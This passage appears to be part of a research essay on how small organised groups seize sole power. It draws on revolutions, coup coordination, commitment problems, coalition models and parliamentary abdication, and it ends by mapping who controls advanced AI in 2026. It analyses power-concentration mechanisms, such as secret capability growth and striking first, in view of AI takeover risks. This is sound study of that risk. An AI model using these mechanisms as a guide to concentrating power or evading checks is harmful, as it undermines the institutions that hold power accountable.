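The Communists were also popular. Soviet troops had freed most of the country and left at the end of 1945, and the Communist agriculture minister had given out land taken from expelled Germans. In a fairly free election in May 1946, the party came first with 38% of the vote and 114 of 300 seats. Its leader, Klement Gottwald, became prime minister in a cabinet of nine Communists and seventeen others.

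The Communists lost ground during 1947. In July Stalin made the Czechoslovak government withdraw from talks on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, and many Czechs resented it. That autumn the police announced that they had uncovered a conspiracy in Slovakia, where the Democratic Party had won the 1946 election, and the Communists used it to end the party's majority in the regional government. The Communists had reason to fear the next national election, due in the spring of 1948.

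On 13 February 1948 a majority of the cabinet told the interior minister, Václav Nosek, to stop filling the police with Communists. He refused. About a week later twelve ministers from three parties resigned, expecting President Edvard Beneš to reject their resignations and either make Gottwald give way or bring the election forward.

The ministers who resigned had miscounted, because the Social Democrats stayed in, as did the foreign and defence ministers, who belonged to no party. More than half the cabinet was still in office, so the government did not fall, and Gottwald asked Beneš to let him fill the vacancies. The ministers who resigned had planned no demonstrations, while the Communists had prepared thoroughly. Communist police guarded public buildings, armed factory workers patrolled Prague, and "action committees" expelled opponents from offices and newspapers. The defence minister,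 who sympathised with the Communists, kept the army in its barracks. Beneš feared civil war and Soviet intervention, and on 25 February he accepted the resignations.

The rest of the takeover took four months. In the May election, voters could only vote for a single list of approved candidates or cast a blank ballot. Beneš resigned in June, Gottwald succeeded him, and the Social Democrats, who had kept the cabinet from falling in February, merged into the Communist Party.

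### Germany, 1918–1919

In early November 1918, with the war lost, sailors at Kiel mutinied rather than put to sea. Workers' and soldiers' councils then took over one German city after another, mostly without a fight. The emperor's reign ended on 9 November. Friedrich Ebert, leader of the Social Democratic Party, formed a six-member government with the Independent Social Democrats, who had split from his party over the war. Berlin's councils endorsed the new government on 10 November.

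Germany's formal arrangement in late 1918 was close to Petrograd's in March 1917, with councils that soldiers obeyed alongside a cabinet of uncertain authority. But the Social Democrats dominated both the councils and the cabinet, and they wanted a parliament. When the national congress of councils met in Berlin in December, about 300 of its roughly 500 delegates were Social Democrats. The councils might have become a rival government, but the congress chose to give way to an elected one. It voted 344 to 98 against making the councils the basis of the constitution, and by a larger margin to hold a general election on 19 January 1919.

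The same congress voted that soldiers should elect their officers. Ebert let that resolution lapse because he had come to depend on the generals. On 10 November General Wilhelm Groener had offered him the army's support against a left-wing revolution if he left the officers in command. On Christmas Eve Ebert sent regular troops against mutinous sailors in Berlin. The troops failed to dislodge them, and the Independents left the government five days later.

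In January a mass protest in Berlin over the dismissal of the city's police chief, an Independent, turned into an attempt to overthrow Ebert. The new Communist Party had just voted to boycott the election, against the advice of its co-founder Rosa Luxemburg. Government forces, including volunteer units called Freikorps that former officers had raised, crushed the rising within a week. On 15 January Freikorps officers murdered Luxemburg and her fellow leader Karl Liebknecht.

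Four days later 83% of the electorate, which included women for the first time, voted. The Social Democrats won 38%, and together with the Catholic Centre and the liberal Democrats they held about three-quarters of the seats. Fighting continued until May and killed over a thousand people in Berlin in March. The assembly adopted a constitution on 31 July. The government had used great violence, but it left the Independents free to compete, and they took about 18% of the vote in 1920.

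### Portugal, 1974–1976

On 25 April 1974 the Armed Forces Movement, a network of mostly junior officers tired of long colonial wars in Africa, overthrew a Portuguese dictatorship that had lasted since the 1920s. The officers promised elections within a year but soon disagreed on most other questions.

The radicals gained ground quickly. Vasco Gonçalves, an officer close to the Communist Party, became prime minister in July 1974. That month the president created COPCON, a command of elite units, and Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho turned it into a base for the revolutionary left. In March 1975 supporters of the conservative general António de Spínola tried and failed to seize power. The radicals responded by nationalising the banks and setting up a Council of the Revolution, a body of officers above the civilian cabinet.

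But the promised election took place on 25 April 1975. Around 92% of voters took part. The Socialists won 38%, the centre-right Popular Democrats 26% and the Communists about 12.5%. The parties had already signed a pact that left the officers in charge, so the vote did not transfer power. It did show that the radicals had little public support.

During the "hot summer" that followed, the Socialists and Popular Democrats left the cabinet and held mass rallies, and crowds in the Catholic north burned Communist offices. In August nine moderate officers on the Council of the Revolution published a manifesto for democratic socialism. They won over much of the officer corps and forced Gonçalves out. His successor had the support of the elected parties but could not get COPCON to obey him. In November building workers besieged the assembly, and a few days later the cabinet suspended its work until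 the army would protect it.

On 25 November, after the Council of the Revolution replaced Carvalho as military commander in Lisbon, paratroopers occupied several air bases. Commandos following a plan directed by Lieutenant-Colonel António Ramalho Eanes defeated them in about a day, with three deaths. Portuguese still argue over who gave the paratroopers their orders and whether anyone intended a full coup. The Communist Party did not commit its followers to the revolt. The moderates could have banned the party that evening or the next day, but one of the nine, Ernesto Melo Antunes, went on television to say that democracy needed the Communists. The party kept its place in the cabinet and won 14% in the parliamentary election of April 1976. The Council of the Revolution kept a veto over laws until 1982.

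### The five cases side by side

In the table, "rivals" are the opponents of the group that ruled alone or might have. Time runs from the fall of the old regime (in Czechoslovakia, the end of the occupation) to either the defeat of the last strong rival or the adoption of a democratic constitution.

| Case | Who held armed force | Did an election come first? | Did rivals act together? | Outside intervention | Time to outcome |
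|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917–1921 (sole rule) | The garrison followed the Soviet; later the Bolsheviks had the Cheka and the Red Army | Not before the seizure; the Bolsheviks lost the later vote and closed the assembly | Only against Kornilov | Foreign troops and supplies for the Bolsheviks' enemies | 4 years |
| Iran, 1979–1983 (sole rule) | Guards and komitehs loyal to Khomeini, beside a weakened army | Yes, several; parliament then removed the elected president | No | Iraqi invasion | 4 years |
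| Czechoslovakia, 1945–1948 (sole rule) | Communist-led police and workers' militia; the army stayed in barracks | Yes; the Communists came first | Three parties did, but the Social Democrats stayed in the cabinet | Soviet pressure, no troops | Under 3 years |
| Germany, 1918–1919 (pluralism) | Generals and Freikorps backed the government; radicals had some sailors and armed workers | Yes, after ten weeks | Yes, with the generals' support | Allied blockade and armistice terms | 9 months |
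| Portugal, 1974–1976 (pluralism) | Radical and moderate officers each had units | Yes, after a year | Yes, parties and moderate officers | Money and diplomacy from both Cold War blocs | 2 years |

Early elections did not by themselves prevent sole rule. Iranians voted five times in a little over a year, and the 1946 election in Czechoslovakia gave the Communists the premiership. The effects of foreign intervention varied. Iraq's invasion strengthened Iran's Revolutionary Guards, foreign help for the Whites let the Bolsheviks pose as patriots, and the Soviet Union influenced Prague without sending troops.

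Cooperation among rivals matches the outcomes best, and its timing mattered. Portugal's Socialists and moderate officers joined forces while the radicals still controlled only part of the army, whereas the Czechoslovak ministers resigned together nearly three years after the Communists had taken over the police.

### Steps the consolidations share

Russia, Iran and Czechoslovakia went through six similar steps, though in different orders. Several of them also occurred in the countries that stayed plural.

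1. The future ruling group gained an armed force that the other members of the government could not command. Portugal's radicals had COPCON, and Berlin's had a division of sailors.
2. Moderates held office, and took the blame for the country's troubles, without the means to enforce their decisions. Portugal's cabinet was in exactly this position in the autumn of 1975, and Ebert's came near it at Christmas 1918.
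3. Rivals gave up positions from which they could have blocked the group, as the Mensheviks did at the congress of soviets, Bazargan did in 1979 and the twelve ministers did in Prague. The German Independents and the Portuguese Socialists also walked out of governments.
4. An emergency made exceptional measures look necessary. Portugal had the failed coup of March 1975, and Germany had the January rising.
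5. The group closed, bypassed or took over the elected institutions that might have limited it. Nobody managed this in Germany in 1919 or in Portugal.
6. It removed its former allies in turn, often with the help of those it would remove next. The victors in Germany and Portugal let their main opponents go on competing for votes.

Portugal had a partisan armed force, a helpless cabinet, a walkout and an emergency within a single year and still became a democracy, so those conditions can't be enough to produce sole rule. Capturing the elected institutions and expelling allies do separate the two groups of countries, but they are nearly what consolidation means, so they do little to explain its causes.

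A more useful difference is whether the election winners already had armed support. In Germany and Portugal, the parties that won the votes had soldiers willing to fight for the result. The Russian SRs won an election but had almost no one to defend it. Banisadr won about eleven million votes and commanded the army, but it stayed at the front. Czechoslovakia fits less neatly because the Communists were the largest party and also had the police, but the majority who had voted for other parties also had no force prepared to act for them. Relying on armed support had a drawback, which is clear in Germany, where the generals Ebert relied on had no loyalty to the republic.

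With five cases, and an explanation fitted to them afterwards, this is a hypothesis to test on other transitions.

### Why a list of successes misleads

Someone who studied only Russia, Iran and Czechoslovakia would probably have concluded that all six steps lead to sole rule. Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) re-examined three influential arguments that relied on cases chosen this way.

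Geddes's first example concerns economic growth. Many scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept labour unions weak, and had inferred that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they restricted unions and strikes, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Growth rose with repression among East Asian countries but not in the wider sample, where differences in repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth and the slope was slightly negative.

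Her second example is closer to the present subject. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that foreign military pressure sets off revolutionary crises in countries with a certain social structure, including a landed class strong enough to obstruct the state's reforms and peasant villages independent enough to revolt. Geddes identified nine Latin American countries that she thought had this structure. She then looked for defeats in war that brought invasion or the loss of territory, and checked whether a revolution followed within twenty years. Of the eight defeats she found, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution, in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

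Geddes does not claim to have refuted Skocpol. Her nine countries were not a random sample, and defeat in war is a crude measure of foreign pressure. Skocpol also used contrasting cases for other links in her argument, though not for this one. Still, Geddes's test shows how much weaker a claimed cause can look once an analyst counts the cases where it was present but the expected outcome did not follow.

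The choice of end date can mislead in the same way. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile up to 1961, when it had fallen sharply, and suggested that Chileans were learning to control it. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no such trend. How a transition is classified depends just as much on the end date. In 1947 Czechoslovakia would have counted as a case of power sharing, and in 1933 Germany would have counted as a democracy that had ended.

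*Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in case studies, argues that researchers should worry about the bias even if they do not mean to generalise. Geddes still sees a use for studies of successes, because they show how an outcome comes about and suggest causes to test. The six steps are findings of this kind. Even with Germany and Portugal added, the five cases are not a representative sample. The split between three consolidations and two pluralist outcomes reflects how the cases were picked, so it cannot show that consolidation happens 60% of the time.

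### How revolutionary episodes usually end

Mark Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton, assembled a much broader set of 345 revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014, including failed ones, for his book *The Revolutionary City* (2022). He defines a revolution as "a mass siege of an established government by its own population" that aims to change the regime and bring substantial political or social change (quoted in Laczó's 2022 interview with him, *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*).

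*Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (Clarke, 2023) examines what followed the 123 successful revolutions in Beissinger's data. These were roughly 36% of 345 attempts, so nearly two-thirds never displaced the old regime. The figure is approximate because the two researchers may have drawn the boundaries of their data differently.

Clarke then looked for counter-revolutions in the ten years after each successful revolution. He counted attempts that involved former officials and used means outside the law to restore a version of the old regime. He found 98 attempts, which challenged 65 of the 123 new revolutionary governments (about 53%). Twenty-two succeeded, bringing down 18% of the new governments.

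A counter-revolution had about a 50% chance of succeeding after a nonviolent revolution, but only about a 10% chance after a very violent one. Clarke attributes this mainly to the armies that violent revolutionaries build on the way to power. Cuba had one revolution of each kind. The largely peaceful uprising of 1933 produced a quarrelsome government that fell to a coup after 100 days. The rebels of 1959 brought their own army and defeated at least three attempts to remove them, including the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs. The statistical comparison controls for national wealth, population and several features of the old regime, but revolutionaries able to win a war may have been stronger from the start in ways that nobody measured.

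A government that survives counter-revolution is not necessarily under one group's sole control. Lenin's regime and a lasting elected coalition both count as survivors. Neither dataset records how often one partner in a revolutionary coalition expelled the others, which is what we would need to know for a comparison with shared control over AI. Figures on dictatorships are somewhat more relevant. More than half of the autocratic regimes that have broken down since the Second World War gave way to another autocracy, though the new autocrats include generals and royal relatives as well as revolutionary parties.

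Revolutions have also changed since the Bolsheviks' time. *Revolution by the numbers* (Beissinger, 2024) reports that 70% of urban revolutionary episodes before 1985 were armed. Since then, 73% have been unarmed and have relied on enormous crowds close to the seat of government. Crowds of that size require a coalition of everyone who wants the ruler gone, whatever else they believe. Such coalitions win more often, but their governments tend to be divided and short-lived. Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 succeeded in seventeen days. Its leaders then quarrelled over property, and the man they had defeated returned to power through an election within a few years.

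Social revolutions, such as Russia's, aim to overturn a country's class structure. They make up less than a quarter of Beissinger's episodes, and he told Laczó that he knows of hardly any new ones since the mid-1990s. They usually took years of civil war, which gave their leaders time to select and train followers. They produced strong political order and greater equality, but also far less freedom and more political killing. The crowd-based revolutions that have replaced them bring modest gains in freedom, which often fade, and leave the old state and its corruption mostly in place. On this evidence, the Russian outcome was always uncommon among revolutions, and the conditions that favoured it have become rarer.

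That applies only to revolutions that need mass mobilisation. A newer database from HSE University (2025) covers 2000 to 2024 and also counts only episodes with mass mobilisation, with a minimum of 1,000 participants. It would not include a takeover by a few people who already hold office.

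## Why can a small organised group defeat larger rivals?

A few people who already hold office can take over a government without mass support, but they need those with weapons, votes or money to obey them or at least stay out of the way. Even a group that most of the country opposes can succeed when its opponents cannot predict what one another will do or rely on one another's promises, or when they surrender their powers in a lawful vote. Political scientists have studied four mechanisms of this kind: coordination, commitment, coalitions and abdication. Each depends on assumptions that some real conflicts do not meet.

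### Soldiers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh examines why some military coups succeed and others fail. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, a situation where each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

Suppose two battalion commanders hear that a coup has begun. They will keep their posts if they make the same choice, whether the coup succeeds because both join or collapses because both stay loyal. If they choose different sides, one may be executed, or they may start a civil war. Either shared choice is stable because neither commander gains by switching sides alone. A commander's guess about what his colleague will do can therefore matter more than his opinion of the government, so a plot's popularity may not determine whether it succeeds.

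Singh argues that both sides in a coup avoid heavy fighting, and usually give up once they are losing, because they want to govern the country without wrecking it. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, presents this as an objection to Edward Luttwak, who treated coups as battles that the more competent side wins through speed and secrecy. Singh also rejected the view that coups are a kind of election among officers, which the side with more support wins. Officers in Ghana told Singh that their politics had little to do with their choice, and that they backed the likely winner to protect themselves and their men.

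The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is one of his main cases. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that troops were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their own men would obey, and called off an attack on the parliament building. Reports that loyal troops were approaching had also helped save Russia's Provisional Government in July 1917.

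Singh's data cover 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238, just over half, succeeded. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) explain in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* that he sorted the attempts by the plotters' rank. Attempts from the top usually involved generals. Those from the middle came from majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, and those from the bottom came from captains, more junior officers and enlisted men. Plotters from the middle and bottom made 197 of the attempts.

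Coup attempts were more likely to succeed when their leaders held higher rank. Singh argues that senior generals have the connections and authority to make a coup look already decided. Junior officers first have to convince others that anyone will follow them, and their attempts more often turn into bloodshed. Battlefield strength does not easily explain the pattern, since colonels control the fighting units more closely than generals do.

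Albrecht and colleagues confirmed the pattern with newer data on 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. They classified plotters by political position instead of rank, and found that attempts by members of the ruling elite were much more likely to succeed than attempts by outsiders. Egypt shows why they didn't rely on rank. In 1952 Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led a coup from outside the regime, although a general took part. In 1954, still a colonel, he used his seat on the ruling military council to push the general aside. Rank describes dozens of other coups just as poorly. Insider coups tended to rearrange the authoritarian elite and preserve the regime, while successful outsider coups sometimes opened the way to democracy.

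A small group therefore has much better prospects if its members already hold positions from which others are used to taking orders. About half of coup attempts succeed, but that rate is a poor guide to any one group's chances. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper that counts 491 attempts and finds almost the same rate, points out that plotters mostly act when they think the odds are good. The data leave out the many who judged their chances poor and did not try.

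The coup attempts also took place mainly in poor countries. Four-fifths of sub-Saharan African states had at least one between 1950 and 2000. Of 29 coups and attempts after 2010, 22 were in countries in the lowest tier of the United Nations' development index, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful if the plotters held power for ten days, which is far too short to show that they consolidated it.

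Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh was wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies are Ghanaian, and his sample begins in 1950, so it leaves out the coups of interwar Europe and Japan. In February 1936 junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and for some hours undecided officers seemed to be leaning towards them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. It collapsed because officers who considered him divine could not imagine their colleagues defying him.

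The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder to explain with this theory. The rebels took over a major television station and broadcast to the nation. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. A small group struggles to control what everyone believes about everyone else when there are so many channels of communication.

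### A rising rival cannot promise to share

Coordination explains how bystanders choose sides once a struggle has started, but not why rivals who could share power start one. Fighting is wasteful, so some division of power would nearly always leave both sides better off than a fight.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that fights can break out even when everyone knows everything relevant, so they don't require either side to misjudge the other's strength or determination, which is a common explanation. A deal can fail because the side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep it later, which is called a commitment problem. Powell writes mainly about states, but the argument applies to any rivals who share a flow of benefits over several years, whose relative strength is changing, and who have no authority above them to enforce a deal.

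Suppose an established faction and a rising one are competing for control of a government. Control is worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total, and both factions value later years as much as the present one. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the fight destroys a fifth of the value at stake. The established faction would win today with a probability of 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to it and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to the rising faction. Next year the established faction's probability of winning will be p.

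If the established faction waits, it can receive at most the whole 10 this year. That leaves 90 to divide next year, or 72 if the two sides fight then. If the rising faction can dictate next year's terms, it will offer only as much as the established faction could get by fighting, which is 72p. Waiting is then worth at most 10 + 72p, so the established faction will fight now unless p is at least about 0.53.

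Powell's own test is more favourable to peace, because he looks for the largest promise that the rising faction would have no reason to break. The rising faction can secure 72(1 − p) by fighting next year, so it won't accept less, but it could let the established faction have the rest. The established faction could then receive up to 10 + 90 − 72(1 − p), or 28 + 72p. If p is below about 0.28, even this is less than 48, and no arrangement can prevent a fight. Between 0.28 and 0.53, peace depends on who sets the terms.

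| Established faction's chance next year | Most it can get by waiting if its rival dictates terms | Most its rival can credibly promise | Value of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 49.6 | 67.6 | 48 | Peace is possible either way |
| 0.40 | 38.8 | 56.8 | 48 | Depends on who sets the terms |
| 0.20 | 24.4 | 42.4 | 48 | Certain fight |

Powell states the general condition in terms of the total still to be shared, B, and the amounts that the rising and the established side could secure by force, M₁ and M₂. With δ for the weight that people give to next period relative to this one, a fight is unavoidable when

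δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side of the inequality is the rising faction's gain in strength over one period, and the right side is what both factions together save by not fighting. In the example they save 100 − 32 − 48 = 20, so a fight is certain if the value of force to the rising faction goes from 32 to more than 52 within a year.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the established faction's chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.2 in one year, it fights. If the chance instead falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches 0.2, the rising faction's best opportunity to use force comes in the fourth year, when it would have a 0.7 chance of winning 56, worth 39.2. A deal that guarantees it this much still leaves up to 60.8 for the established faction, well above 48, so the same overall decline no longer makes a fight inevitable. If the rival can dictate terms,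 there is much less room for a deal, and even a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 in the first year would be fast enough to cause a fight.

Peace is also harder to maintain when fighting is less destructive. If a fight destroyed only a tenth of what was at stake, fighting would be certain at any p below about 0.43. A takeover that would leave the ministries, factories and data centres intact is more tempting than one that would ruin them.

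This mechanism gives a temporarily strong group a reason to strike before its strength declines. The Czechoslovak Communists were in roughly that position in early 1948, when they had the police on their side but expected to do badly in the coming election. But the mechanism can also work against small groups. In Powell's example, the established faction attacks first and probably wins, so a small group whose power is growing fast may provoke its own defeat.

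Powell finds the same logic in surprise attacks. A side that keeps talking gives up the advantage of striking first to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, being attacked lowers it by f, and d is the share that fighting destroys. Patient rivals are then sure to fight if 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. If fighting destroys a fifth and the contest is otherwise even, they will fight if whoever attacks first wins more than 62.5% of the time.

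Concessions can have a similar effect when they hand over a source of power. James Fearon, whose work Powell extends, modelled two states bargaining over territory that also affects their military strength. He found that they never fight as long as small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly. They may fight over something like a mountain pass, which changes the odds abruptly. In Powell's version, fighting destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, and a jump in the odds of at least d/(1 − d) ensures a fight. If d is a fifth, that is a jump of 25 percentage points. In domestic politics, the equivalent of the pass might be control of an interior ministry or the right to countersign orders to a garrison.

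Sharing power can also be expensive, since each side may have to keep arming to deter the other. A fight can then look cheaper because it might end that expense for good. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

The model treats a fight as a final lottery that removes the loser, but real wars often end in a settlement. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting could solve the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other completely. This gap is serious for wars between states but less so inside one country, where the winner can often abolish a rival party or disband its militia. But domestic rivals may also have courts, elections or a neutral army that can hold the stronger side to its promises,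 and where these work, the commitment problem goes away.

### Coalitions that survive their own victory

With more than two rivals, strength is a poor guide to who will rule. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) shows this with a model of politics without enforceable promises. Each player has a known amount of power. Any group with more than half of the combined power can permanently expel the others, and the remaining group can then split in the same way. Each player wants above all to stay in the final ruling group, and prefers that group to be small so that its own share is larger.

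Suppose four players have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so it takes more than 11 to expel anyone. The player with 10 could pass that threshold by joining with any one of the others, but none of them should agree, because the player with 10 could expel its partner once the two were alone. A group of three that included the player with 10 would be no safer, because the other two members would have at most 9 between them.

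Suppose four players have 3, 4, 5 and 10 units of power, and a group can expel the others if it has more power than they do. The three weaker players have 12 together, so they can expel the 10, who loses everything. They then have no reason to expel one another. The 4 and the 5 could expel the 3, but the 5 would then expel the 4, so the 4 refuses to take part. The 3 refuses to pair with either of the others for the same reason. The three form a self-enforcing coalition, meaning a ruling group in which no smaller group is both able and willing to expel the rest. They share power despite distrusting one another because the 3 and the 4 need each other as protection against the 5.

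Their arrangement depends on the balance among them. If the 5 later grows to 8, it outweighs the 3 and the 4 together and can rule alone. The other two would then have helped remove the only player who could have restrained it. Something similar happened to the Left SRs, the Bolsheviks' temporary partners.

Only relative power matters, so doubling every player's strength would change nothing. Stricter rules for expelling members do not necessarily protect them, because a rule that makes a pair secure can break up a larger coalition. Suppose that expelling someone from the group of 3, 4 and 5 required more than two-thirds of the power instead of more than half. The 4 and the 5 could expel the 3, since together they have three-quarters of the total. The 4 could now safely take part, because the 5 would have only 5/9 of their joint power and could no longer expel it afterwards.

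The players in this model know one another's exact strength and work out every later expulsion in advance, whereas real politicians misjudge both. The Mensheviks and SRs who walked out of the congress of soviets did not reason this way, and the Tudeh in Iran went on helping Khomeini against one group after another until its own turn came. The model also treats a coalition's power as the sum of its members' power, which is rarely accurate, since two armies with rival commanders may be weaker together than apart. Players who lose in the model cannot come back with foreign help, as the Whites tried to do.

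The model still helps to work out who could expel whom once a common enemy had gone, and to explain why a ruler might choose weak subordinates. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of later research, lists hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence as a common habit of dictators trying to stay in power. Such rulers face threats from both their own supporters and the public.

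### Parliaments that vote away their powers

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed the Enabling Act, which let Adolf Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote was 444 to 94, although some accounts give 441 in favour. Social Democrats cast all the votes against the act, and every other party present voted for it.

Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933. His Nazi party and its conservative partners won a narrow majority in an election in early March, but changing the constitution required two-thirds. The Nazis kept all 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. Even with the Communists gone, Hitler was 31 votes short, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, and he persuaded the Catholic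 Centre Party to support the Enabling Act.

No party could have blocked the Act alone. With 538 deputies voting, it needed 359 votes, and the government parties had about 340. If the Centre's seventy or so deputies had voted against it and everyone else had voted as they did, it would still have passed. The Centre and its smaller Bavarian sister party could have defeated it together.

Ivan Ermakoff's *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008) examines why deputies would give up their own institution's power. He studies the Reichstag's vote for the Enabling Act in March 1933 and the French National Assembly's vote of 10 July 1940, which gave Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers, including the power to write a new constitution, by 569 votes to 80. He finds three familiar explanations each incomplete or misleading: that the deputies gave in to coercion, that they misread the danger, and that they had come to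 share the other side's ideas.

Armed men of the SA and SS, the Nazi paramilitary organisations, intimidated deputies from inside and outside the chamber, as Deutschlandmuseum's *The Enabling Act abolishes the separation of powers* describes. But fear alone cannot explain who gave way. The Social Democrats were in far greater danger than the Centre, since the Nazis had already arrested some of their colleagues, yet all 94 who were present voted against the Act. The Centre's deputies all faced the same armed men but disagreed about what to do. More than a dozen opposed the Act at the party's private meeting, then voted for it to keep the party united.

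Deception only partly explains why the Centre's deputies voted to give Hitler the new powers. He told the Reichstag that he would use them only in emergencies, and he had promised the Centre written assurances. But Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from the party, warned his colleagues that no one had ever asked a parliament for anything so monstrous. The assurances had not arrived when the voting started, and the deputies voted yes without them.

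Ideological collusion is another weak explanation. The Centre had just fought an election against the Nazis, and Germany's Catholic bishops kept their general warnings against Nazism in place until five days after the vote. The Centre's leader, Ludwig Kaas, had his own reasons for wanting an agreement with Hitler, and historians have long argued over whether he traded votes for a treaty with the Vatican. But his motives would not explain why deputies who distrusted Hitler followed Kaas.

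Ermakoff argues that deputies who faced a serious and uncertain threat tried to match their behaviour to one another's. A deputy who refused alone would have put himself in danger and achieved nothing, though the risk might have been tolerable if many refused together. So each deputy tried to find out what the others intended. He could watch what they did, sound out the few he trusted, or take his cue from a prominent colleague's public statement. When Kaas came out in favour, an opponent in the Centre had good reason to think that most of the party would go along and that his own vote would make no difference. The effect of fear on each deputy therefore depended on what he expected the others to do.

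This is close to Singh's account of soldiers in a coup, except that the people who gave way here used their legal power to abolish it. A group of rulers can therefore get rid of a larger body without overpowering it. The loss is hard to reverse, because the body that could have withdrawn its consent has given up the authority to do so. Germany's judges accepted the Act, and the Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that they regarded Hitler's government as legitimate and went on serving it.

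This theory has trouble explaining the Social Democrats, who also looked to one another but all refused. Mutual alignment explains why a group acts together better than it explains which choice the group makes. *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2016), a commentary on Ermakoff's book, discusses this difficulty. Ermakoff's two main cases also both ended in surrender, so they cannot show how often parliaments under similar pressure hold out.

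The vote may also have mattered less than its fame suggests. By then, an emergency decree issued the day after the Reichstag fire of 27 February had suspended civil liberties, and the police had arrested thousands of Communists. Many historians regard that decree as a more important step towards dictatorship. Handing over parliamentary power also does not always lead to dictatorship. On 2 June 1958 French deputies gave Charles de Gaulle a mandate to write a new constitution. An article on the research site Politika counts this as another abdication, but France continued to hold free elections.

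### Speed, secrecy and uneven growth

Fast change is most harmful when the people affected cannot respond in time. The "year" in the worked example represents one round of bargaining, the time rivals need to notice a shift, negotiate a new arrangement and carry it out. If a legislature needs two years to do this, a shift in power over eight months is sudden. In a rapid transition, the same growth in AI capability could therefore be safe between two companies that can rewrite a contract in a week but dangerous between a company and a parliament.

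The less time officers or deputies have to coordinate, the fewer people they can consult and the more they rely on whoever speaks first with authority. The Reichstag heard the final arguments for the Enabling Act and passed it on the same day, with a recess of a few hours in between. But haste does not always help the attackers. In Moscow in 1991 and in Turkey in 2016, the defenders also needed only hours to convince people that the coup was failing.

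Secrecy helps plotters until they act, but then they need publicity, because people can't join a side they haven't heard of. Powell assumes that everyone is fully informed, which leaves out secrecy. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro include it in their paper on shifts in power that are fast enough to cause war, which Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces. They argue that most such shifts come from deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If rivals can see the investment, they can deter it by threatening to attack before it shifts the balance of power. If they can't see it, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes against a state that was building nothing.

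Hidden growth is particularly dangerous inside a coalition. In the earlier example with players of strength 3, 4, 5 and 10, the 5 might grow to 8 before anyone has expelled the 10. If the 3 and the 4 know about this, they will not help expel the 10, because the 8 would then expel them. Under the model's rules, the stable outcome is for the 3, the 8 and the 10 to share power. None of them outweighs the other two together. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the pair would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses. The 4 loses its place even though it is stronger than the 3, because the 8 and the 10 would rather share with the smaller partner.

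Now suppose the 8 has kept its growth secret. The 3 and the 4 still think it is a 5, so they join it in expelling the 10, and the 8 then rules alone. The real balance of power is the same in both versions of this example, so whether three players rule or one depends on what the others know about it.

When a faction grows slowly and visibly, a fight is less likely, but power can still become concentrated. In the gradual version of Powell's example, the established faction can do better by making a deal each year than by fighting, yet its chance of winning a fight still falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A faction can therefore accept a fair deal every year and end up too weak to refuse the next one.

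## Who holds power over advanced AI in 2026?

No single body controls advanced AI in 2026. A few developers build the most capable systems, but they depend on other companies' chips, data centres and money, and governments can stop them from releasing or selling a model. The US executive branch prevailed in several of this year's disputes, using legal orders in some and only informal requests in others.

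### The centres of power

| Centre of power | What it can compel | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Customers' compliance with terms of use | Any use they refuse to serve, if no rival product will do |
| Boards and controlling shareholders | A change of chief executive or strategy | Mergers and releases |
| Investors | Conditions on new money | A funding round |
| Staff | Very little formally | Research and operations, if they leave together |
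| Chip and cloud suppliers | Prices and delivery dates | Training and large-scale use |
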